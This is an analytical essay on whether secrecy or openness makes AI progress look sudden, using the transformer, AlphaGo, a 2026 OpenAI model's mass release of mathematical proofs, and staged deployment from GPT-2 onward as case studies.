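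The transformer is the best historical test of whether openness makes progress smoother. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), published in June 2017, both described the design and reported its results on machine translation. The transformer scored 28.4 from English to German on BLEU, a 100-point scale for how closely a translation matches human ones. The best earlier system, which combined several models, had scored 26.4. From English to French, the transformer beat the best earlier system by only half a point.

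The saving in compute was more striking. A smaller transformer beat every earlier English-to-German system after 12 hours of training on one machine with eight chips, using about a twenty-third of the compute needed to train the previous best system. Any well-equipped laboratory could have trained it, so the conditions for a sudden jump were unusually good.

Estimates of the jump's size vary. Epoch AI estimated that the transformer gave the same improvement as using about 7 times as much compute, with a range from 3 to 46. That was nearly two years of algorithmic progress at the time. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain over the LSTM at about 77-fold for training runs of the size common in 2017. That would be about four years of progress at a threefold gain a year, though the 77-fold figure is extrapolated from very small models. Both estimates are well below the decade of progress that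 AI Impacts counts as a moderate discontinuity.

Much of the effect came later. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gain had grown to 352-fold by 2023, because the transformer's advantage increases with compute. Epoch AI's reconstruction also shows training compute rising sharply around 2018 and 2019 before returning to its earlier growth rate. The transformer may have encouraged that spending, since it can spread its calculations across many chips at once better than older designs could. But the surge took a couple of years, as developers learned to use the design and built larger models. Epoch AI found no strong evidence that algorithmic progress sped up drastically over the period, although its data may not have been enough to detect a smaller change.

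The transformer case gives some support to premise 4. Because Google published the design in 2017, outsiders could see it as a better translation system two years before OpenAI used the same basic design for GPT-2. If Google had kept it secret and then released a much larger model in 2019, the public would have seen the new design and the extra compute arrive together. But the transformer was still a leap even though Google published it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress consists of long periods of refinement interrupted by rare changes of architecture, and research was mostly open during the period they studied.

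### Data that could settle the question

Researchers could test premise 4 by measuring how much of the total improvement in AI capabilities came from the few largest steps, both before and after the leading companies stopped publishing their methods. If the premise is right, that share should be larger in the later period. The comparison would have to account for how often companies released models and how quickly their compute grew, because both affect the size of a step regardless of secrecy.

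A second test would be to follow many developers for a year after someone publishes an important method. If publication causes jumps, the capability of the best available models should rise above its earlier trend within about one training cycle. If publication smooths progress, many developers should add small improvements over a longer period. DeepSeek's publication of R1's method barely changed the best available capability. This fits the formula above, because OpenAI already had such a method and more compute than DeepSeek.

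AI companies hold the most useful evidence. A dated record of every model's test results, including unreleased models, would show whether a company's best internal models improve in small steps that outsiders see as one large jump at release. If the internal record has jumps as large as the public one, secrecy is not their cause. The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 are a start, but they cover only selected models and leave out most of what reinforcement learning adds.

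## AlphaGo in 2016 and the surprise of Go experts

A partial record of this kind exists for AlphaGo, the program DeepMind used to beat the world's best players of the board game Go. DeepMind built AlphaGo in private and later published strength ratings for its successive versions. Many experts had made forecasts beforehand, so we can compare these with how strong AlphaGo actually was.

### The two matches

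In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and it is hard to tell who is winning. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but until October 2015 no program had beaten a professional Go player on the full board without a head start.

AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion, from 5 to 9 October 2015 and won all five formal games. They also played five faster, informal games, of which Fan won two. DeepMind kept the match private while *Nature* reviewed its paper, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016). According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo*, DeepMind held back the news so that it would appear with the paper, which came out on 27 January 2016. The delay had more to do with the customs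 of scientific publishing than with fear of competitors.

AlphaGo's next opponent was Lee Sedol of South Korea, the winner of 18 international titles. They played in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016 for a $1 million prize. AlphaGo won 4–1, losing only the fourth game. The match also influenced China's AI policy.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo combined two kinds of neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves. One kind, the policy network, proposed moves. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it could predict the human's next move 57% of the time. DeepMind then trained a second version by having it play against earlier copies of itself, and this version beat the original in more than 80% of games.

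The value network estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind trained it on another 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) describes estimating the winner as so hard that people had believed it impossible.

The search plays out many continuations in simulation. At each position $s$, it follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

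$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $Q$ is the move's average result so far, $P$ is the probability that the policy network gave it, and $N$ is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search therefore starts with moves that the policy network favours and turns to others as it goes on. When it reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one quick simulated game played to the end. It finally plays the move that the search tried most often.

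### What experts expected

In July 2014, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), three computer scientists who worked on Go programs, wrote in *Go-bot, go* that progress had slowed over the previous few years. They believed that programs would "eventually" match human grandmasters but gave no date. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, guessed that year that a win without a head start was "maybe ten years" away, though he said he didn't like making predictions. 361points recalls in *Thoughts on AlphaGo* that the average estimate for reaching even the lowest of the nine professional ranks was ten years. Go players were even more sceptical. The Associated Press reporter Youkyung Lee (2016) wrote in *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game* that the Go community had expected computers to need a few generations.

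Some forecasts were much closer. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated from the trend in Go programs' strength that they would overtake human players in four years. Early in 2015 Michael Bowling, who had built a program that essentially solved a form of poker, predicted that this would take five years at most. Nobody had surveyed experts systematically, so "a decade away" describes only a common opinion among the people journalists and researchers quoted.

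After the January announcement, professionals could study the games against Fan, and many were unimpressed. Myungwan Kim, a professional of the top rank, told the American Go E-Journal (2016) that AlphaGo might beat him, "but I don't think it can beat Lee Sedol." SiliconANGLE reported that Kim, reviewing the games, found AlphaGo's play gentle and rather slow and thought it didn't understand the value of the initiative (moves that force the opponent to respond). Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* records that Schaeffer expected Lee to win, while the Go official Hajin Lee thought the chances were even.

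DeepMind had better information than the professionals. In February, according to a second-hand report in the forum thread *Google's AlphaGo defeats Fan Hui 2p, 19x19, no handi, 5-* (2016), professionals gave Lee a 97% chance of winning. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, replied that the company's internal tests were "telling us something different".

Lee's own confidence fell slowly and then collapsed. On the day of the announcement, *Game over?* (2016) quoted him as "confident that I can win at least this time". On 22 February he predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1 and judged the October version slightly weaker than himself, but said that the result would be hard to guess in a year or two. At a press conference on 8 March, the day before the first game, he had just heard an explanation of the algorithm and said that it "may have acquired human intuition to some extent" (*Lee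 still sure of beating AlphaGo*, Korea JoongAng Daily). He still expected to win the match, but Yoon's *Human-AI showdown begins 1 p.m* (2016) reports that he now thought he might lose a game through a human mistake.

Bostrom's *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem* quotes Lee's reactions to the first three games. Lee said he was "very surprised" after the first because he hadn't thought he would lose. He was "quite speechless" after the second and "kind of felt powerless" after the third.

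### What was already public

Most of AlphaGo's methods had already been published. Its form of tree search dates from 2006, when programs began to judge a move by playing out many random games from it. Before then, faster computers had barely improved Go programs, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. The new search could use extra processors, and programs rose from weak to strong amateur level within about ten years.

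Networks that predict moves were public too. According to a University of Alberta course timeline, DeepMind and researchers at the University of Edinburgh independently published theirs in December 2014 and February 2015. David Silver and Aja Huang, who went on to lead the AlphaGo paper, co-wrote DeepMind's, so the company had given a strong hint of what it was working on. These early networks chose moves without search. DeepMind's won 11% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program. The network DeepMind had trained through self-play by late 2015 won 85%, also without search.

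Other programmers had begun to add such networks to tree search, including those working on Facebook's DarkForest. By January 2016 it had reached the amateur rank of 5 dan on a popular Go server, two or three ranks higher than a few months earlier. A new version of Zen, a leading commercial program, briefly reached 7 dan that month, reportedly with the help of neural networks. A well-informed outsider at the end of 2015 would therefore have expected programs to improve quickly, even without knowing about the match against Fan.

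The value network was the main ingredient missing from the public record. Researchers had trained networks to evaluate Go positions before, but only for weak programs or small boards.

### Whether AlphaGo broke the trend

DeepMind rated AlphaGo and its rivals on the Elo scale, where a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games and corresponds roughly to one amateur rank. The table combines the ratings in the 2016 paper with those in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind published in October 2017. The two papers' ratings for the version that played Fan differ by only four points, so their scales are comparable. GPUs are graphics processors, which are well suited to running neural networks, and TPUs are chips that Google designed to run them.

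| Program | Hardware | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| GnuGo (methods from before 2006) | 1 CPU | 431 |
| Pachi | 16 CPUs | 1,298 |
| Crazy Stone (2015) | 32 CPUs | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo, October 2015, one machine | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo, October 2015, version that played Fan | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo, March 2016, version that played Lee | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |

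AI Impacts measures discontinuities in years of earlier progress, which can be roughly estimated from these figures. Crazy Stone is 1,498 points stronger than GnuGo. If the best programs gained those points between 2006 and 2015, they improved by about 166 points a year. At that rate, the version that beat Fan was about seven years ahead of trend, and the version that beat Lee was about eleven years ahead. Only the version that beat Lee passes the ten-year threshold for a moderate discontinuity, and it does so narrowly.

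The estimate could be wrong in either direction. All the older programs ran on 2015 hardware, so the trend excludes gains from faster computers, and the true gap was probably smaller. Including the neural-network versions of Zen and DarkForest would shrink it further. But Schaeffer and colleagues thought that progress had recently slowed, and a slower trend would make the gap larger. Ratings based mostly on games between programs may also exaggerate how much one version would outperform another against people.

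Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that Go programs took more than 30 years, ending in 2017, to progress from the level of a human beginner to that of the best players. That slow rise is compatible with a jump, because AlphaGo covered the last part of the range very quickly.

### How much was compute and spending

*Performance Trends in AI* (Constantin, 2017) points out that AlphaGo had far more hardware than its predecessors. At one computer Go event in November 2014, programs ran on laptops with two processor cores.

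When DeepMind restricted AlphaGo to a single GPU, its rating fell to 2,181, about 250 points above Crazy Stone. The full system led Crazy Stone by about 1,200 points, so roughly four-fifths of that lead depended on having more than one GPU. But the hardware was useful only because of the method. With both networks switched off, AlphaGo rated 1,457 on a machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, well below Crazy Stone. Neither the chips nor the networks would have achieved much alone, so it makes little sense to credit a fixed share of the gain to compute.

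Training was less expensive than the match hardware suggests. The 2016 paper describes a little over four weeks of training on 50 GPUs, and the *AlphaGo tutorial slides* give six weeks. Many companies could have paid for that, but fewer would have paid the paper's 20 authors to work on a board game. DeepMind also had to pay for the experiments before the final training run. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* leaves open whether computer Go would have jumped at all if there had been an economic incentive to work on it. But small teams had done most of the earlier work, so part of AlphaGo's lead probably came from a rich company entering a neglected field.

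### Dividing the surprise among four causes

Experts were surprised in January 2016, when they learned that a program could beat a professional, and again in March, when they saw one beat Lee. Four causes could have contributed: the secrecy about the match against Fan, AlphaGo's improvement between the two matches, a real advance in method, and experts' failure to follow published research. Their importance differs between January and March.

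DeepMind kept the Fan match secret for less than four months. Coulom's guess was wrong by more than eight years, and it would have been just as wrong if DeepMind had announced the result immediately. DeepMind had also been improving AlphaGo in private before the match, but its first paper on move prediction had appeared only ten months before the match. Even if that whole period counts as secrecy, it accounts for only a small part of the error.

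AlphaGo's ratings give some idea of how much experts could have learned from the literature. Without the value network, AlphaGo on one machine was rated 2,416, about 490 points above Crazy Stone. That version combined tree search with a policy network, which predicts moves, and both ideas were public. The value network added 474 points. So an attentive reader could have foreseen the ideas behind about half of the single-machine lead. This estimate is generous, because DeepMind's policy network was much more accurate than other groups' (57% against 44%) and few outsiders could have run it on eight GPUs.

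The largest cause of the January surprise was therefore the advance in method, together with the resources to exploit it. Closer reading of the literature would have shortened many forecasts from ten years to perhaps five, as Bowling's forecast shows, but a reader could not have predicted from the work available by 2015 that a program would beat a professional that October.

The March result surprised experts mainly for a different reason: they were judging an out-of-date program. The Fan games and the method had been public for six weeks, yet Schaeffer, who knew the field well, still expected Lee to win. Since October, DeepMind had enlarged both networks, trained them for longer, and moved the system to faster chips. It had also retrained the value network several times on games played by the full AlphaGo, whereas the October version had learned from games played by the policy network alone.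 By DeepMind's ratings, these changes added 595 points, enough for the March version to beat the October one in about 97% of games.

Kim's judgement of the October games may well have been correct, and nobody knows whether the version that played them would have beaten Lee. The 5–0 score against Fan was compatible with a program only slightly stronger than him, since a player with just a 55% chance of winning each game has about a 5% chance of winning five in a row. The ratings in the paper implied that AlphaGo should beat Fan in about four games out of five, which fits its eight wins in ten games, and Lee was much stronger than Fan.

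The advance in method was the largest of the four causes, because it accounts for predictions that were off by years. Undisclosed improvement between the matches comes second. It misled people for only a few weeks, but those were the weeks when people were making predictions about the Lee match. Unread research comes third, and the delay in announcing the Fan match is a distant fourth.

### Sixty games by an anonymous player

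Around New Year 2017, a new version of AlphaGo played 60 online games against top professionals and won them all. DeepMind had published nothing about this version, later known as AlphaGo Master, and entered it anonymously. The concealment was more complete than in the Fan match, because the players did not know what they were facing.

Master was 1,119 points stronger than the version that beat Lee and ran on a twelfth as many TPUs, so better methods must account for the gain. Silver and colleagues' 2017 paper shows that Master already used most of the approach DeepMind published that October: a single network, with a newer design, that both proposed moves and judged positions, and a new way of learning from self-play. DeepMind therefore kept a large advance to itself for at least nine months after the games.

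Outsiders could tell from the 60 wins that the player was extremely strong, but not how strong. If its opponents had a 5% chance of winning each game, it would still have won all 60 about one time in twenty. The games therefore showed only that it led the professionals by at least about 500 Elo points. DeepMind could learn much more by playing its own versions against each other.

AlphaGo gained about 120 rating points a month from October 2015 to March 2016, and it improved at almost the same rate from then until January 2017. Three versions are too few to show whether progress inside DeepMind was steady or sudden, but the ratings are consistent with steady progress that outsiders saw as two large steps. AlphaGo Zero, the successor described in the 2017 paper, learned the game from scratch and after 36 hours of training overtook the version that beat Lee. Its strength rose smoothly over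 those hours, but anyone who checked only once a week would have seen a sudden jump.

### Secrecy and the size of the steps

AlphaGo lends some support to premise 2, that secret advances last long enough to accumulate. A delay of just under four months hid about 450 points of DeepMind's progress, compared with the 50 or so it would have hidden at the old rate of about 166 points a year. Outsiders who assumed that DeepMind was improving at the field's usual rate would therefore have badly underestimated its hidden progress.

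The evidence for premise 3 is more mixed. If DeepMind had published AlphaGo's rating every month from the start of 2015, outsiders would have seen a series of steps, and by October they would have known that a professional was about to lose. But the program would still have made about seven years of ordinary progress in less than one year. The size of that gain came from AlphaGo's method and the resources behind it, and secrecy made the gain look instantaneous.

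Publishing the method did not prevent the second surprise. The January paper explained how AlphaGo worked in enough detail for specialists to follow, but most professionals expected Lee to win in March. An up-to-date rating of AlphaGo, even without technical details, would have helped them predict the match better than the paper did.

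## Mathematical results from an unreleased model in October 2026

In 2026 mathematicians had advance warning, unlike Go professionals before AlphaGo played Lee. On 8 September OpenAI announced that it was training an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", its best public model, and that this new model had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Mathematicians were still shocked when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by the same model on 6 October.

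### What OpenAI posted

The manuscripts cover 372 open problems. OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000, so the model made progress on about 9%. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error and soon repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues call this normal for research at this level.

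Many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, puts the share at about 42% in the first days. OpenAI kept adding more, and by November the Xena Project, which promotes Lean, put the share at about 45%.

One of the results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Many practical problems require finding the best of an enormous number of options, such as the way to split a network into two groups with the most links between them. Such problems are often NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for one would also solve thousands of others that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Programmers therefore settle for approximate answers. The conjecture implies that, for a wide range of these problems, doing even slightly better than one standard approximation is also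 NP-hard. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), quotes her as saying that the model's proof relies on a completely new and bizarre construction, and that nobody could read the paper without help from AI.

Another result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis places all the zeros that matter on the centre line of a vertical strip. Until October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin, narrowing region at each edge. The model's proof rules them out in the eighth of the strip nearest each edge. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Calegari as saying that nobody had imagined proving this without proving the whole hypothesis.

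The model also proved that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory. It found faster ways to multiply large numbers and compute Fourier transforms (which break signals into frequencies), beating a speed barrier from the 1960s. The improvement is so slight that Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to use the new Fourier method soon.

### What people expected

OpenAI had been publishing signs of progress all year. In February it released an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). In May it announced that a model had disproved a conjecture about Paul Erdős's 1946 problem on distances between points. On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results that an internal version of GPT-6 Astra had produced on ten open problems.

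The August results had already unsettled some specialists. Yuen (2026) wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that they affected him personally in a way that earlier announcements had not, because one of them settled a question he had spent a couple of years on as a graduate student. Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that outsiders didn't know whether Astra was a big jump over existing models.

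The September announcement was much larger. OpenAI's model proved that a smooth flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The question had been open for about 90 years and was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. A week after the announcement, in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson recalled that twenty years earlier even sceptical colleagues would have agreed that it would be time to panic when AI solved such problems, and he thought that time had come.

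Even so, more than three dozen mathematicians reacted to the October release with words such as "overwhelming", "surreal" and "unprecedented", according to Signal Desk. These reactions are a weak measure of surprise because they show how people felt afterwards, not what they had predicted. The number of results is another rough measure. OpenAI announced one major result in May and ten in August. Growth at that rate would have produced about 80 by 6 October, roughly a fifth of what OpenAI posted. But two data points are a weak basis for a trend, and the count depends heavily on how many problems OpenAI chose to try.

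Some people changed their forecasts. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. In November he said he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and gave the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason. Others adjusted less. Aaronson recounts in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that someone at a dinner on 19 November, six weeks after the release, asked him whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years off. He advised against being sure of such things, and woke the next morning to news of a proof.

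### How far ahead the internal model was

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) dates the start of the new model's training to 28 August, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the October results to the same model. The disclosure lag can therefore be measured from that date, but its length depends on what outsiders were waiting for. The last column of the table gives the factor of hidden progress, assuming sixfold progress a year.

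| What outsiders gained | Date in 2026 | Days after 28 August | Hidden factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that a much stronger model existed | 8 September | 11 | 1.06 |
| Evidence of what it could do across mathematics | 6 October | 39 | 1.2 |
| Use of OpenAI's next leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 81 | 1.5 |

The last row gives the minimum wait for access. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's new frontier model, but Astra may be worse at mathematics than the internal model. If so, outsiders had been waiting for more than three months by early December.

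All three lags may also be measured from too late a date. By 1 September, four days into training, the model was already doing well enough for OpenAI to try it on every open Millennium problem. The largest pretraining runs take months, so the training that began on 28 August was probably a later stage, such as reinforcement learning, for a model that OpenAI had already pretrained. The methods behind the model could be much older than the model.

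The time lag is also weak evidence of the size of the gap in ability. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September, scored about 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult problems with known answers. Even a far better model could have gained only about two more points. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the test as saturated. Just before OpenAI announced a stronger model, outsiders had therefore lost one of their best tools for comparing models in mathematics, because the test was saturated and not because of secrecy.

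Astra was not far behind the internal model in at least one respect, since it translated the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean and checked it in 17 hours. The clearest measure of the gap would be how many of the same 4,000 problems Astra can solve with the same amount of computing per problem. If it could solve 300, anyone with a subscription could already have obtained most of the October results, and the surprise came from OpenAI's decision to try so many problems. A count of only 30 would mean that the internal model was far ahead.

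### Spending, methods and release delays

Heavy spending explains September's Navier–Stokes proof better than it explains the October results. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once in the group that found the proof, and they produced about 130 billion tokens (word fragments) in 88 hours. Scientific American put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

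Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results, by contrast, came from one agent answering a single prompt. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive subscription. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. The Navier–Stokes proof therefore used at least 6,500 times as many tokens as a typical October result. OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for the result on the zeta function, which Leech and colleagues suspect took much more than three hours.

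The cost per result had not obviously risen since August either. OpenAI valued the tokens behind its ten August solutions at about $2,000, or $200 each, which is within the October range. Both figures probably leave out failed attempts. If each of the 4,000 attempts in October cost as much as a successful one, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million. OpenAI may have spent about as much on 4,000 problems as it had on Navier–Stokes alone. Spending on that scale helps explain the number of results, but not how a single agent solved problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

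That ability may well rest on secret methods. OpenAI described the model's improvement as a "step change" and has not explained how it trained the model. For the October results, it published the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning in only ten cases. But outsiders could not distinguish a secret method from much more reinforcement learning with known methods. If OpenAI did have a secret method, it gave the company only a short lead, since Anthropic's models produced the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

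There is stronger evidence of an ordinary delay before release. Astra reached its first outside users 33 days after OpenAI announced its August results, and on 6 October the company said it was working to release the new model responsibly. This delay kept mathematicians from testing the model themselves. But even a delay of 81 days hides only a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. A delay that short can't explain the increase from ten results to 372 unless progress was unusually fast that summer, or a modest gain in ability brought many problems within the model's reach at once.

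### Two weeks of results in one day

Suppose that a model produces $r$ results a day and its developer publishes them every $B$ days. Then

$$\text{results per release} = rB, \qquad \text{average wait} = \frac{B}{2}$$

A productive model can therefore fill a very large release even if no result waits long. The file names of some main manuscripts give an idea of $B$. The proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and of the result on randomness are both dated 23 September, 13 days before the release. If the model produced all 372 results at a steady rate over those 13 days, it produced about 29 a day, and the average result waited less than a week.

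The true delay may have been longer, because at least some of the manuscript dates must record revisions. One is 7 October, the day after the release. But the model's training began on 28 August, so none of its results can have been more than 39 days old at release. Even spread over that whole period, the results would average between nine and ten a day.

OpenAI seems to have held the results back partly to decide how to publish them. It had been consulting an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and drew on the group's public recommendations from late September. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes how the September announcement led to a dispute over credit for related unpublished work, which gave mathematicians good reason to want rules for publication. Holding results back to consult affected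 the size of the release in the same way as holding them back to hide a lead would have.

Daily publication would have removed the spike on 6 October, but it would not have made the change gradual. Mathematicians would have seen perhaps 29 results on the first day, which would still have been astonishing after ten in August, and after a few days they could have estimated the rate. Specialists would still have faced 722 manuscripts within a fortnight. Aaronson wrote the day after the release that almost nobody had yet understood any of the proofs.

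For premise 3, the case confirms that a developer can create a visible jump by releasing many advances together, even if it hid each one for only a few weeks. It is much weaker evidence that secret methods had piled up over a long period. OpenAI's methods stayed secret before and after the jump, so revealing them can't have caused it. OpenAI released a set of results on 6 October but kept the model to itself, so the release did not let outsiders do anything new with AI.

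The September announcement also shows that a true statement about capability can give little warning. OpenAI told the public within 11 days that it had a much stronger model, but its only example was a problem that took 10,000 agents to solve, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that such results would remain rare and expensive. By then OpenAI could have tried one agent on a few hundred open problems and published the success rate. At the 9% it later achieved, 300 problems would have yielded about 28 results, enough for mathematicians to infer that hundreds more were within reach.

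## The case for releasing AI systems step by step

In October 2026, mathematicians received hundreds of results at once from a model they couldn't use themselves. Under the opposite policy, incremental deployment, a developer releases steadily stronger systems, and people can try each one before the next arrives. The public then sees capability rise in steps without learning anything about methods, so the policy might achieve what openness is expected to achieve in premise 4.

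### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI first tried a form of step-by-step release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with more than ten times as many parameters as its predecessor. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced the model in February. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it released only the smallest of four versions. In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing the larger versions one at a time. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) explains that the intervals between releases gave OpenAI time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

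| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Growth over the previous version | Credibility of its text (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – | – |
| May | 355 million | 2.9 times | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 2.2 times | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 2.0 times | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University. The last doubling in GPT-2's size raised the score by only 0.19 points, which OpenAI gave as a reason for releasing the full model. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute, found that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have helped prevent it, but the lack of strong evidence is equally consistent with the view of critics who had said from the start that the danger was exaggerated.

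OpenAI controlled the pace for only a few months. In February, it published a paper on GPT-2 but not the training code or data. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Other developers had released larger language models by the time the full GPT-2 came out.

### OpenAI's change of position

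OpenAI had already finished the largest GPT-2 model when it released it in stages. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI set out its later policy of releasing each new model and learning from it while building the next, arguing that a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one. In a footnote, OpenAI wrote that it had been wrong to think it should release everything, and that it now wanted to find safe ways to share access to its systems and their benefits.

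In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI said it had once imagined AGI arriving in a single discontinuous moment, but now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If AGI arrives suddenly, developers can only practise for that moment by treating today's models with more caution than they seem to need, as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. If progress is continuous, developers can make the next system safe by learning from the current one.

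Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who was closely involved in the GPT-2 decision, disputed this history. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he said none of the caution rested on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly, and that GPT-2's gradual release foreshadowed the later policy. The 2019 announcement supports his first claim, since it lists dangers such as fake news and spam. His second claim has weaker support, because OpenAI adopted staged release only in May, as a revision of its February decision, according to MIT Technology Review.

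"Continuous" is also vague. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* calls OpenAI's message about the pace of development confusing and asks what the term means. Successive systems can differ greatly, as the tenfold increase from GPT to GPT-2 shows, so a company could describe its progress as continuous and still surprise people with every release.

### Three reasons for gradual release

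OpenAI has given three reasons for incremental deployment: developers learn from real use, society adapts while the stakes are low, and waiting builds an overhang.

Learning from use matters because developers can't foresee everything that people will do with a model. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made it hard to plan without experience of real use. But lessons from one model help with the next only if the two are similar. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Nolan that the approach works best when releases are very frequent and the changes between them are minor. He doubted that OpenAI's future systems would be that similar. OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, objected that gradual rollouts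 can expose the public to harmful capabilities before developers have fully dealt with them.

Gradual change gives people and governments time to understand AI, adjust the economy and write regulations before mistakes become very serious. To adapt, the public has to see what the systems can do, and release alone may not show them. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called the gap between how most people use AI and what it can do "immense".

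The overhang argument is that if AGI comes later, chips will be cheaper and more plentiful, so developers could scale it up faster. Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* (2024) quotes OpenAI's 2023 claim that reaching AGI sooner would probably lead to a slower takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang". Takeoff here means the rise from the first AGI to much more powerful systems.

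This argument supports building systems early, but by itself it doesn't support releasing them. A company could train the strongest models it can afford, leave no compute idle and release nothing. The public would still face a jump when the company revealed its models.

### Showing the product and hiding the method

In February 2019 OpenAI published GPT-2's method and results but withheld the full model. Four years later it sold access to GPT-4 but kept the method secret. A developer can therefore release its systems step by step while keeping its methods secret, as OpenAI has done since 2023.

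None of the three reasons for gradual release requires published methods. Developers can learn from customers who don't know how a model works, and governments can respond to its abilities without knowing either. Incremental deployment can therefore substitute for the openness about methods in premise 4 as a way to limit the size of the jumps the public sees. It may work better, because people can learn what a system does sooner from a product than from a published method.

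Releasing systems step by step works less well for showing outsiders what is coming. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that in mid-2023 OpenAI saw the first results that made it confident it could scale up the training of reasoning models. The public first saw such a model, the preview of o1, more than a year later. That gap is the clearest sign of how long OpenAI had been developing the method before the release, although the early results were far from a finished o1. OpenAI released other models in the meantime, including GPT-4o, but their users could not have learned from them how well the new method was working, and these releases did not prevent the modest jump that came with o1.

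Incremental deployment is also easier to stop than the publication of methods. Once a method is public, other groups can use it to develop the next models, as they did with GPT-2. A company that has released only products can keep its next model private, leaving outsiders with no way to continue its work. This control is useful if a model turns out to be dangerous, but it also lets the company end the gradual releases whenever it wants.

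### Christiano's version of the overhang argument

Paul Christiano, who led a team at OpenAI that trained language models with human feedback, gave a fuller version of the overhang argument in 2023. Critics had said that such work made AI more useful and so hastened dangerous systems. Christiano replied that if researchers had avoided it, people would have underestimated AI for longer. He argued that progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once people realised their mistake and invested more. The same reasoning supports releasing systems step by step, because a company that hides a model's abilities could also cause people to underestimate AI.

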